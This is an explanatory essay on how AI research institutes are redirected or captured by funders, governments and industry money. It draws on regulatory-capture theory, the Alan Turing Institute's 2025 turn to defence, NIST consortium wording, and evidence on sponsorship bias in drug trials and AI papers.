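# How AI research projects are compromised: funding, procurement and organisational drift

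## What it means for an AI project to be compromised

An AI project is any organised effort to research, build or evaluate AI systems, whether a company, a public institute, a university group or a nonprofit runs it. These projects rely on outsiders for money, computing power, data and customers, and those outsiders have interests of their own. A project is compromised when it makes a lasting change to what it studies, reports, builds or permits, and that change serves an outside interest or yields to an unexamined pressure at the expense of the project's stated purpose. A spy or a blackmailer can cause this, but so can a grant renewal, the terms of a large contract or a series of small concessions inside the organisation.

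In an invented example, a government and two foundations set up an institute to test the AI systems that hospitals buy and to publish every result. In its first year it publishes fourteen evaluations, five of them damning. In the second, a large supplier offers free computing power and early access to its models, provided that it can comment on drafts for sixty days before they appear. The director accepts because the institute cannot otherwise afford the computing power. In the third year the government asks for more help with installing AI in hospitals, and the director replaces two departing evaluators with engineers. Drafts begin to miss their deadlines because each round of comments leads to another. By the end of the fifth year the institute has twice the staff, a good reputation among suppliers and a useful set of installation guides, but it has published no evaluation for eighteen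 months. This happened without spies or threats, and the minutes record a sensible reason for every step.

That is compromise even if nobody intended it. Capture is compromise in which one identifiable outside party gains lasting influence over the project's decisions. The supplier would have captured the institute if it had come to decide which drafts were published. A pathway is the chain of steps that leads from a pressure or an actor to the compromise, and several pathways affected the institute at once. It relied on computing power that it could not have replaced in time (resource dependence), its main funder's priorities changed, and it moved away from its commitments by steps that each looked reasonable (organisational drift).

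### Theft, sabotage and redirection

Several things in an AI project are worth protecting. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Producing the weights takes training data, computing power and staff who know the methods. Evaluation results show the project, and sometimes the public, what a model can do and where it fails. Release decisions determine who gets the model, when, and with which safeguards.

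Theft means that someone copies the work. A rival then has it too, but the project can go on with its purpose. Sabotage means that someone damages the work, for example by corrupting training data or falsifying test logs. Redirection means that the work comes to serve another purpose, while the machines run normally and the files stay in place. Spy stories mostly concern theft and sabotage, and prosecutors have brought cases over espionage against AI companies. Funding, drift and procurement (a government's buying of goods and services, including its contract terms and its power to exclude suppliers) mostly lead to redirection.

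Security research has concentrated on theft, for good reasons. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Stealing such techniques could save years of work. The report lists 44 ways an adversary might do so, and the experts consulted for it rated human routes, such as careless conversation, as highly feasible even for weak adversaries. Its central remedy is compartmentalisation, which leaves fewer people with a complete picture of the work. This makes sense as a defence against theft, but it probably makes redirection harder to spot, because fewer people can notice that the unfavourable results have stopped coming out.

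European governments now treat the two problems together as research security. The Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation of 23 May 2024 on enhancing research security* (2024) defines the term to include both the unwanted transfer of critical knowledge and malign influence on research, such as pressure that leads researchers to censor themselves. The ministers judge, without giving figures, that outsiders exploit cooperation that looks genuine more often than they use deception, theft or coercion. They also count a research organisation's financial dependencies among its vulnerabilities. Their definition of malign influence covers only influence by or from countries outside the Union, so it would not apply if a domestic ministry and a domestic supplier did everything that happened to the invented institute.

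### What can be redirected, and who may redirect it

A project can change direction in its research agenda, findings, publication, safeguards or permitted uses. In any of these, a proper change and a compromise can look much alike from outside, as these invented pairs suggest.

| What changes | A legitimate redirection | A compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Research agenda | A funder opens a competition for work on medical imaging, and groups choose to apply | A group drops its audits of a cloud provider because it fears for its free computing power |
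| Findings | A sponsor spots an error, and the researchers correct it in a published note | Researchers soften an estimate after a sponsor complains, and tell no one |
| Publication | A laboratory holds a paper for ninety days while a company repairs a security flaw | A sponsor's right to comment turns, by repeated delay, into a veto |
| Safeguards | A company removes a filter after tests show that it blocks harmless medical questions | A company cuts its safety testing to meet a customer's date and leaves its published policy as it was |
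| Permitted uses | A company rewrites its terms to admit military customers and announces the change | A company quietly lets one customer do what its terms forbid |

Funders, voters and customers have legitimate claims on what a project does. A ministry may ask a publicly funded institute to do more defence research, as a British ministry did with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science. A foundation may stop paying for work it no longer thinks useful, and a customer may buy elsewhere. No project has a permanent right to other people's money on its own terms. Critics who call every change of priorities a capture are in effect claiming that projects have such a right.

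Funders can also limit their own influence. Operating income and philanthropic gifts funded the RAND report on algorithmic insights, and RAND states that its clients, donors and grantors have no influence over findings or recommendations. RAND also says its own staff initiated the research, which matters because a funder with no influence over findings can still decide which subjects get money.

### Where the idea of capture comes from

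The study of capture began with regulators. Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. He used trucking as an example. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds for those that served two or more and so competed with trains. Stigler found looser limits in states where farmers had more trucks, where the roads were better, and where the railways' average haul was longer, so that trucks threatened them less.

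Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the original article, although later writers attached it to him. He described the problem of regulation as discovering when an industry can use the state for its own purposes and when the state singles out an industry to use for purposes alien to it. An AI company with a large government customer may be in the second situation.

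Stigler later advised scholars to deduce what a policy was for from what it did. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject that shortcut. They cite the economist Roger Noll, who observed that all regulation redistributes income, so that a search for winners is virtually certain to succeed. On their own definition, capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges it should be able to produce:

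- an account of the public interest that others could show to be mistaken;
- evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- evidence that the industry intended the move, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Scholars can easily accept weak evidence of capture, as their use of an 1892 letter shows. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to advise a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, because the commission would come to share the railways' view. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railways captured their regulator. Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only that one observer with a stake in the outcome expected this to happen.

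They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would be better off scrapping or replacing it. The distinction applies to AI projects too, since an institute partly diverted from its purpose may still be worth its budget.

Some scholars set a lower standard for capture. At a panel covered by The Regulatory Review, the law professor Sidney Shapiro argued that capture can at least be inferred when an agency frequently adopts rules that favour the firms it regulates. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), defines the term far more broadly, as the process through which special interests affect state intervention in any form, which would include ordinary lobbying. Carpenter and Moss admit that requiring intent may cause them to miss real cases, but they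 think over-diagnosis is far more common.

Work on AI has mostly followed Stigler in studying how companies influence governments. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) sorted the industry's influence on policy into 27 mechanisms under five headings: direct influence such as lobbying, conflicts of role such as officials who move to companies, market power, evasion of law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They coded 100 news articles and found 249 instances of these mechanisms.

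The list of mechanisms is more useful than the counts of how often each appears. Two annotators read each of the 100 articles separately, and before conferring they chose identical mechanisms for only 21 articles and shared none for 35. The counts also depended heavily on which articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection and in 3% of the 75 from Reuters. Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs, and they cannot tie any mechanism to a regulatory outcome, so a label in their data falls well short of what Carpenter and Moss would require as evidence of capture. Nearly all the mechanisms act on the rules for AI, not on AI projects. The main exception is the funding of research and education. An earlier interview study, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, also touched on that route. Of its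 17 AI policy experts, 10 named academic capture as a channel of industry influence and 15 named agenda-setting.

### Compromise without a culprit

It is fair to ask anyone who accuses a named party to prove intent. That test doesn't suit the invented institute well, because the supplier may have wanted only accurate reports. Carpenter and Moss note that bureaucratic drift, coincidence and mistakes can look like capture. Any of these can take a project far from its purpose, even if nobody intended it.

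In *Institutional Corruption Defined*, Lessig (2013) describes institutional corruption as an influence that diverts an institution from its purpose, or weakens its ability to achieve it, much as a nearby magnet deflects a compass. The influence is legal, and perhaps ethical by current standards. It must be regular and predictable, and others must be using it to produce the deviation, which rules out mere laziness. The deviation need not be bad. For example, the Washington Post's reporting "corrupted" the Nixon presidency in Lessig's sense, and few people regret it.

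Thompson (2018), in *Theories of Institutional Corruption*, explains that the people involved rarely see the problem because the damage comes through practices the institution needs, and nobody has to have a corrupt motive. American legislators, for example, have to raise campaign money, which gives donors influence over them. Research grants and donated computing power fit that description closely. Thompson also discusses the philosopher Seumas Miller's rival view, which would reserve "corruption" for cases where somebody could have known better and call the rest "corrosion". Miller's example of corrosion is a court system that declines over decades of poor funding without anyone being to blame.

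"Compromise" covers both what Miller calls corruption and what he calls corrosion. "Capture" implies that someone is to blame, so anyone who uses the word needs the kind of evidence that Carpenter and Moss describe.

### Three questions to ask of any change

A workable test for compromise needs to separate it from legitimate redirection without requiring anyone to read minds. Three questions do most of the work:

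1. Did the change go against the project's stated purpose?
2. Would it have happened without the pressure?
3. Did people accountable for the change decide it openly?

The answers that indicate compromise are yes, no and no.

A charter, founding grant or published policy usually establishes a project's original purpose. In an article for the online publication ProMarket, Carpenter suggested that scholars could infer the public interest from the statutes legislators have passed. Founding documents can show a project's purpose in the same way, but only if they are specific. Lessig observes that an institution without a purpose cannot be corrupted in his sense. A project whose charter commits it only to "beneficial AI" is close to having no purpose, since almost any change will fit those words.

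The hardest question to answer is whether pressure caused the change. The institute may have stopped publishing because hospitals stopped sharing their data, and not because of the supplier's comments. Telling such explanations apart requires separate tests, which often give only a probability. If the change would have happened anyway, the project may have a management problem, but that pressure did not compromise it.

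Openness matters because it lets other people object. Thompson's principles for legislators are independence, fairness and accountability, which require them to decide on the merits, play by the rules and sustain public confidence. Carpenter and Moss similarly judge that deregulation through elected bodies is less likely to be capture than deregulation that an agency carries out by itself, since voters have had their say. The criterion has a weakness because a board can decide openly while a funder is threatening it. Such a board should at least announce the threat along with the decision, so that outsiders can judge how free the choice was.

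The invented institute fails on the first and third counts and probably on the second. Suppose instead that in the third year the trustees had published a proposal to turn the institute into an installation service, heard the objections, amended the charter and offered the unfinished evaluations to a university. The institute's output by the fifth year might have been exactly the same, and some people would still think the trustees had chosen badly. But the hospitals would have known for two years that nobody at the institute was checking what they bought, and they could have looked for someone else to do it.

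## How a public funder redirects a research institute

The invented institute gave way to its supplier because it could not have replaced the computing power in time. In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the American organisation theorists Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued more generally that outsiders have power over an organisation to the extent that they control something important to it, can decide freely who gets it, and have few rivals who could supply it instead. Managers therefore work hard to keep those outsiders content.

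The process often starts when one funder generously supplies a large share of a research institute's income, and managers hire staff and sign leases relying on that money. This becomes resource dependence once the institute's reserves would run out before it could find a replacement. Because managers know this, they begin to guess what the funder would like, put forward proposals they expect it to favour, and let other work lapse when contracts end. Part of the research agenda may therefore have changed before the funder asks for it.

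The guessing leaves little trace, because nobody has to write it down and managers can defend each choice on its merits. The money is easier to follow, and outsiders can calculate two simple measures from published accounts.

### Two measures of dependence

Funding concentration is the sum of the squares of each funder's share of income. An institute that gets 70%, 20% and 10% of its money from three funders scores 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. With four funders at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, it scores 0.30. Economists use the same sum to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. An institute with a single funder scores 1, and one with equal funders scores 1 divided by their number. A score of 0.54 is therefore slightly more concentrated than the 0.5 of an institute with two equal funders.

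The second measure divides the months the reserves would last by the months needed to replace the largest funder. With six months of reserves and an eighteen-month search, the result is one third, and the reserves would run out a year before new money arrived, forcing closures. A result above 1 means the managers could refuse the funder's demand and the institute would survive.

Neither number shows that a funder has used its power, and neither reflects the terms of the funding. A funder that has committed money for five years has less power over an institute than one that decides on funding every year.

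### The Alan Turing Institute before the minister's letter

The British government set up the Alan Turing Institute in 2015 as the national institute for data science and added AI to its remit two years later. It is a charity whose members are five universities and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which is part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the state's research funding body. Its income in the year to March 2025 was £49.0 million, of which £20.3 million came from EPSRC and £14.4 million from a partnership with the defence and security services (Alan Turing Institute, *Annual Report 2024-25*, 2025).

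Both funders are arms of the British state, and the Charity Commission's *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE* makes it possible to count them as one. Counting them separately gives the institute a healthy-looking concentration score of between 0.26 and 0.30, depending on how one divides up its smaller partners.

| Year to 31 March | Total income | Government grants | Government contracts | Government share |
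|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £37.3m | £19.0m | £2.9m | 59% |
| 2022 | £51.1m | £35.0m | £2.7m | 74% |
| 2023 | £52.5m | £32.1m | £5.6m | 72% |
| 2024 | £45.0m | £21.9m | £9.0m | 69% |
| 2025 | £49.0m | £24.2m | £12.9m | 76% |

If the state is counted as a single funder, the score for 2025 is at least 0.57, worse than the 70/20/10 example. The right figure depends on whether the government can make its various bodies act together.

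The institute's reserves were also thin. The trustees put six months of operating costs at £9.2 million and held £11.1 million in free reserves, enough for about seven months. Replacing EPSRC would have taken longer than that. EPSRC knew the institute well, yet its last review began in May 2023 and led to a new grant only in May 2024. A new funder would probably have needed more than a year.

EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024) found serious faults two years before any minister intervened. Its independent panel praised the research but listed five areas of concern, with governance first. The founding agreement gave every board member a veto, which slowed decisions, even though the founding universities no longer paid any core funding. Some researchers elsewhere saw the institute as a competitor for grants. UKRI auditors, working in parallel, could give only "limited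 assurance" about how the institute spent research grants, partly because staff did not fill in timesheets consistently.

The panel set four conditions for further core funding: a new governance structure, a clearer strategy, a five-year financial plan, and an implementation plan that named the activities the institute would drop. It also criticised the funder, EPSRC, for recently paying core funding one year at a time, which it judged had kept the institute from planning ahead. The panel wanted a national institute to be independent of "corporate or other vested interests" and to have a defined role towards government.

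The panel backed the choice of subjects in the institute's own strategy, "Turing 2.0", published in March 2023. The strategy committed the institute to three "grand challenges": defence and national security, environment and sustainability, and health. Two of the panel's seven independent members worked for the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, but the panel did not ask for defence to come first.

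The institute rewrote its constitution in February 2024. In May, EPSRC awarded it £100 million over five years, with annual funding rising from £18 million to £22 million and a review halfway through. Managers then reviewed more than 100 research projects and decided to close, spin out or complete 78 of them. Staff objected, and at the end of 2024, 93 of them signed a letter expressing no confidence in the leadership.

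Those closures seem to have been decided before the minister wrote in July 2025, because the chief scientist, Mark Girolami, had said in April that only 22 of 104 projects would go forward. *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*, in the trade publication *Computer Weekly*, presented them as a result of the minister's intervention. The Alan Turing Institute places them in the financial year that ended in March 2025, and attributes them to its board's strategy and EPSRC's conditions. The trustees had some reason to play down a minister's influence when they signed that account in December 2025, but Girolami's April statement is consistent with its dating.

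### The letter and what followed

In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to Doug Gurr, the chair of the Alan Turing Institute. The prime minister had just committed Britain to a NATO target of spending 5% of national income on defence and security by 2035. As the BBC reported in *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*, Kyle wanted the institute to put defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities" first, and suggested overhauling its leadership. He made further government investment depend on "delivery of the vision" in his letter. He wrote that work outside defence "would need to be reoriented", and that the institute's long-term funding could be reviewed the following year.

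Kyle acknowledged that the institute was independent. Holyrood's *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence* quotes him arguing that its "current reliance on public funding" meant it needed to deliver value for taxpayers. He was openly using the institute's resource dependence as a justification. Ministers had few other ways to influence the institute. Alex Chalmers, an editor who broadly shared Kyle's aims, pointed out in UnHerd (2025) that ministers do not choose the chief executive or the chair, and that by law they cannot interfere in funding decisions once they have approved UKRI's strategy. Chalmers expected the institute's leaders to wait until political interest faded.

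The institute welcomed the letter at once, and within weeks Gurr told staff that it would "step up at a time of national need". The BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus* reports that Gurr had already set up a senior working group of government officials and institute staff. Gurr added that defence should not be the "sole focus", and that some work on health and the environment would continue in line with the aims of the government and private investors.

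By then about 50 of more than 400 employees had learned that their jobs were at risk, according to *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (2025) by Civil Society, a news service for charities. Staff had also complained anonymously to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. Their complaint covered eight issues, according to the BBC's *Staff fear UK's Turing AI Institute at risk of collapse*. They accused the leaders of misusing public funds and presiding over a "toxic internal culture", and warned that the institute could collapse if it lost the £100 million grant.

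These were allegations, and the institute replied that an independent investigation of an earlier complaint, made to UKRI, had found no cause for concern. That finding is less reassuring because UKRI said it had not investigated the complaint itself but had passed it to the institute's own whistleblowing team. The complainants, like the minister, wanted new leaders, so they were not simply defending the old order.

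Jean Innes, the chief executive, announced her resignation on 4 September 2025, saying that the transformation she had overseen was nearly complete. Kyle moved to another post in a reshuffle the same month, but the change of direction continued. The board commissioned a former Royal Air Force commodore, Blythe Crawford, to advise on how the institute could support the government's ambitions in defence and intelligence. Innes's eventual successor, George Williamson, had run the government unit that builds gadgets for the British spy agencies. In October 2026 Williamson said that "national resilience" would be the institute's main focus (Stan, 2026, *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*).

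The regulators and funders moved more slowly. Civil Society reported in *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025) that the Charity Commission had opened a compliance case by early September 2025. The Commission issued guidance to the institute in March 2026. UKRI published the results of the midterm review in April. In *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, it recognised "clear evidence of scientific excellence" but called overall strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". The reviewers recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core, the return of external scientific advice, and a value-for-money framework agreed with EPSRC. UKRI asked for a plan by September. On 30 November 2026, Times Higher Education reported in *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026)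 that a midterm review had found "positive progress".

### Political redirection or overdue accountability

The government's defenders have a good case. The public pays for most of the institute, and a spokesperson for Kyle's department told Times Higher Education that it was therefore fair for ministers to have "some kind of input" (*UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*, 2025). Under the previous government, an independent panel had documented the faults in the institute's governance. Kyle also wanted the reforms to reduce the institute's dependence on government money from 2026-27, which a minister seeking control would be unlikely to request. Chalmers argued that the institute had been slow to see the importance of large language models, and that its defence team was the part that people working in AI respected most.

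Critics answer that these complaints do not justify a shift to defence. Bad governance is a reason to reform governance, and poor value for money would be as much a reason to improve the health projects as to end them. Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs a parliamentary group on AI, did not think a defence focus "inherently problematic". He objected to using it as cover for institutional failure, and to making it almost the institute's whole work, which he called "a perversion" of the original mission. Harin Sellahewa, a computing professor quoted in the BBC's *Head of UK's Turing AI Institute resigns after funding threat*, doubted that others would still see such a narrow body as the national institute for AI.

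Each side is right about a different change. The changes differ on the three questions from the previous section: whether the change went against the stated purpose, whether it would have happened without the pressure, and whether accountable people decided it openly.

The process behind the 78 closures was legitimate, because the closures followed a strategy that the institute had published, and a public review had made funding conditional on a list of discontinued activities. EPSRC applied pressure, but it did so openly and for stated reasons. Staff may still be right that managers chose the wrong projects or handled the cuts badly.

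The decision to put defence first is harder to judge. The institute's charitable object is to further education for the public benefit in "the fields of data sciences", and defence research fits that as well as anything else does. But the change is a real departure from Turing 2.0 and its three challenges. Defence work would probably have grown anyway, given that government contracts rose from 5% of income in 2022 to 26% in 2025, but the institute had shown no sign of ranking it above health before Kyle wrote. The decision was fairly open, since the press had the letter within weeks, the chair answered it publicly, and the threat to the funding was plain to see. On balance, this was a legitimate redirection by an elected government, but it used means that the law on research funding seems designed to discourage.

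The institute's work on digital society and policy looks worst on the test. One of Turing 2.0's three goals was to inform public debate and advise policymakers, which sometimes means telling ministers what they do not want to hear. According to the same account in Times Higher Education, after Innes resigned, Gurr and other leaders allegedly told staff that digital society and policy did not interest ministers. If that is accurate, managers were sorting research subjects in a private meeting by what they thought the funder wanted. The Alan Turing Institute now describes this work as a function that responds "flexibly" to demand. The evidence is thin because it rests on staff recollections, and an external review of the programme that the institute commissioned in 2024-25 may have given other reasons for shrinking it. Publishing that review would do much to settle the matter.

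### New wording at NIST

An American case from the same year involved hardly any money. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, housed the US AI Safety Institute. Companies, universities and nonprofits joined the institute's consortium by signing cooperative research agreements. In March 2025 the journalist Will Knight reported in *Wired* that a new version of the agreement had dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of members and added a request to prioritise reducing "ideological bias".

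Under American law, a federal laboratory can share staff and facilities through such an agreement but cannot pay its partner. A consortium member's funding concentration would therefore not show how much influence NIST had. Members stood to lose access to the agency and a say in its standards, which no other body could offer.

NIST belongs to the executive branch, so the president's authority over it was much clearer than Kyle's over a British charity. President Trump had also announced the policy openly, in a January 2025 order that called for AI systems free of ideological bias. But members received the new wording in a contract, and the public learned of it from a reporter. The wording went against the consortium's founding purpose and would not have been introduced without the change of government, so the judgement depends on whether the January order counts as an open decision about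 this research. It probably does for the general direction, but hardly for the removal of fairness as a subject. Knight's report concerns the text of the agreement, and a member could have signed it and carried on as before.

### Whether military money distorted American physics

Historians have debated a much larger case of the same problem. After the Second World War, the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission supplied most of the federal money for physics in American universities. In *Behind Quantum Electronics*, Paul Forman (1987) argued that this funding changed the character of the discipline as well as its size. Physicists moved towards techniques and devices that the military could use, such as masers and atomic clocks, while still believing that they were following their own curiosity. In Forman's view, they had largely lost control of their field.

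Daniel Kevles (1990), in *Cold War and Hot Physics*, objected to the claim that military funding distorted postwar physics. That claim depends on a comparison with the physics that would have developed without the military, and nobody can say what that would have been. Physicists had also helped to build the military funding system, which paid for a great deal of fundamental research.

Kevles's objection is strong against claims about a whole discipline, which has no charter or agreed purpose, but weaker against claims about an institute. Turing 2.0 has a publication date and names three subjects, so anyone can compare the institute's later agenda with it. Forman's point about belief applies to both disciplines and institutes. If scientists can drift towards a funder's interests while sincerely feeling free, asking staff whether anybody has interfered will not establish much. A dated record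 of what they planned to study before the money came would be better evidence.

### What protects an institute

An institute with larger reserves can hold out longer against a funder's demands. The Turing Institute would have needed about £18 million in free reserves to last the year that EPSRC took to decide, about £7 million more than it had. Few public funders would want a charity to hold that much of their money in the bank. A long grant with fixed conditions gives much the same protection at no extra cost, provided that the funder cannot reopen it at will. The £100 million award had nearly four years to run when Kyle raised the prospect of a review.

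Having several funders helps only if they are independent of each other. The research council and the security agencies appeared separately in the accounts but answered to the same government. Private and philanthropic money gave the institute some protection, since staff heard that health and environment work might continue on funds from outside government. In January 2026 Meta put $1 million into an institute fellowship programme, as Computer Weekly reported in *Alan Turing Institute fellowship programme boosted by $1m from Meta*. Corporate sponsors also bring pressures, but managers have more freedom with several funders who want different things than with any one of them alone.

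A charter protects an institute from being redirected only if its objects are specific enough that the trustees could breach them. Trustees of an English charity must pursue its objects, whatever a minister prefers. But the Turing Institute's objects are broad enough to permit a defence laboratory, a school or a weather service, so this duty gave its board no ground for refusing a minister. If the objects had included "to publish independent assessments of how public bodies use AI", the trustees would have had to continue that work, or seek a formal change to the charter and defend it.

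The 2023 review also had the side effect of making it harder for the founding universities to resist a funder. The old constitution let any one of them block a decision. The panel had good reasons to want that veto removed, because it slowed decisions and risked giving the founding universities too much weight against the rest of the field. The new constitution gives an independent chair the casting vote, and the board reached an even split between university and independent trustees in June 2025, a few weeks before Kyle's letter arrived. The universities could therefore no longer have stopped the turn to defence, though they might well have accepted it. An institute that abolishes vetoes over daily business could keep one for changes to its core purpose, and require a public vote of the trustees whenever a funder asks for such a change.

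## What industry money does to AI research

A company that pays for AI research can influence it by funding the groups whose work it likes, hiring their students and withholding data about its own products. It seldom needs to put its wishes in writing, as Peter Kyle had to do when he wrote a letter about what he wanted from the Alan Turing Institute. The press had a copy of that letter within weeks.

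Industry money may change which questions researchers ask, who gets hired, what results they report and what they leave unpublished. Each effect needs its own evidence, because a count of research topics can't show whether anyone slanted a finding, and a set of favourable findings can't show what went unpublished.

### Selection and influence

If the university groups a company funds publish papers more favourable to its products than other people's papers, the money may have changed what the researchers did (influence), or the company may have picked groups that already agreed with it (selection). Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, point out that selection works even if the company leaves its researchers entirely alone. Drug companies, for instance, once funded heart researchers whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular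 heartbeat were safe and effective. The funding helped those researchers rise to the top of their field without any of them having to change their mind.

Most data sets cannot separate selection from influence, because they consist of published papers sorted by funder, and either process would produce the same difference between the groups. A better study would follow the same researchers before and after a grant, alongside applicants whom the company turned down. It would be better still if the company chose at random among its best applicants, because any later difference between those it funded and those it didn't would be due to influence. None of the studies of AI research described below has data of this kind.

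Influence and selection need different remedies. A contract that bars the sponsor from changing drafts protects researchers from influence, but it does nothing about selection, since the researchers already believe what they write. Countering selection requires other funders with different preferences. Selection skews the field as a whole, but it is hard to call any single project compromised, because the group would have done the same work without the money.

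### The evidence from drug trials

Medicine has the best measurements of how industry funding affects research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues completed in 2017 for the medical evidence network Cochrane, pooled 75 papers that had compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with studies that had other sponsors. *Epistemic Corruption* puts the number of trials compared in those papers at more than 8,000. The results are risk ratios, so 1.27 means that an outcome was 27% more common among the sponsored studies.

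| Outcome | Papers pooled | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy results favour the sponsor's product | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favour it | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Results on harms favour it | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 13 | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |

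If 60 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The reviewers rated the evidence moderate for efficacy, low for conclusions and very low for harms, where the interval is too wide to support a finding either way.

Sponsored studies did no worse on most of the usual checks, such as random assignment, follow-up and selective reporting of outcomes. They did better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. The tilt must therefore come from something these checks miss, perhaps how the company chooses what to compare its drug with or which trials to send to a journal. A more innocent explanation is that companies may mostly pay for trials of drugs that earlier work has shown to be promising. Lundh and colleagues conclude that an industry bias exists, but a ratio of published results cannot rule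 this explanation out.

The estimate has been stable. An earlier version of the review, summarised in *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*, pooled 1,588 studies and produced an estimate of 1.24. More recently, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reported that 92% of trials funded only by companies favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. That comparison has no independently funded group, so it probably understates the gap between industry-funded and independent trials.

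AI researchers cannot simply borrow the figure of 1.27 from medicine. As *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains, the medical comparison works because most trial reports declare their funding and because trials within one area are often similar enough to pool. AI papers are much less uniform. A drug trial also tests whether a drug beats its comparator, whereas a typical AI paper presents its authors' own method and nearly always reports that it works, whoever funded the work. As in medicine, though, an AI study can pass every standard check and still favour its sponsor.

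### Which questions get asked

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used the acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences to identify their funders. The share with company funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, the median company-funded paper received 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or charitable funding and 10 for papers with none.

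The medians are a safer comparison than the more dramatic percentages in Gnewuch and Ruas's abstract, which says that 12% of company-funded papers achieve high impact, against 4% and 2% for the other groups. They got these percentages by dividing each group's h-index by its number of papers. The h-index is the largest number h for which h papers have at least h citations each, and it grows roughly with the square root of the number of papers. A random quarter of the publicly funded papers would have about half the h-index and therefore twice the percentage, although the papers would be no better. The method inflates the percentages of small groups, and the company-funded group is by far the smallest.

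The other two findings in the paper's full title, greater insularity and a bias towards recent work, are real but small. Company-funded papers cite one another about two percentage points more than average, but the other two groups cite their own papers even more disproportionately. The works cited by company-funded papers are on average 4.79 years old, against 4.92 and 5.03 for the other groups, a difference of three months at most. Gnewuch and Ruas also report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and conclude that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation in them. That share is normally the square of the correlation, which here is under 2%.

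This does not show that money caused the citations. Companies may choose to fund researchers who are already cited, and researchers cite papers on tools such as PyTorch, Meta's machine-learning library, because they use the tools. The "Big Tech" in the title also includes any funder that was neither public nor non-profit. Citation counts also don't show what a paper concluded.

The best source on research topics is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025). They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a language model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. They then searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risky uses of AI after release, and credited each institution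 in proportion to its share of the authors.

By that count, 4% of company papers dealt with such risks, including medical use, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Strauss and colleagues call this severe neglect. But the share for universities was only 6%, and companies devoted more of their papers to safety and reliability as a whole (16%, against 12%).

Companies published 8 papers on misinformation and universities published 53. Adjusted for each group's total output, the companies' rate was about a third of the universities'. On accuracy, which covers hallucinations and coding errors, companies published 24 papers and universities 28, which made the companies' rate about twice the universities'. Commercial interest would explain both differences, because customers notice wrong answers and may leave over them, while misinformation often harms people who aren't customers. The numbers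 are small, though, and a keyword search will miss papers that use other words.

The shortage of research on deployed systems may have causes other than industry money. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, most of them academics, and interviewed 17. The main obstacles to studying real people were a lack of time, funding and participants. Researchers with a technical background also tended to value such studies less. So a group without industry backing may still prefer benchmarks because they are cheap and familiar.

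### Who gets hired

*Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) cites an estimate that about 70% of new doctoral graduates in AI go straight into industry. A student who hopes for one of those jobs may choose a thesis topic to suit employers, much as managers at a dependent institute guess what their funder would like, and this influence would not show up in a count of grants.

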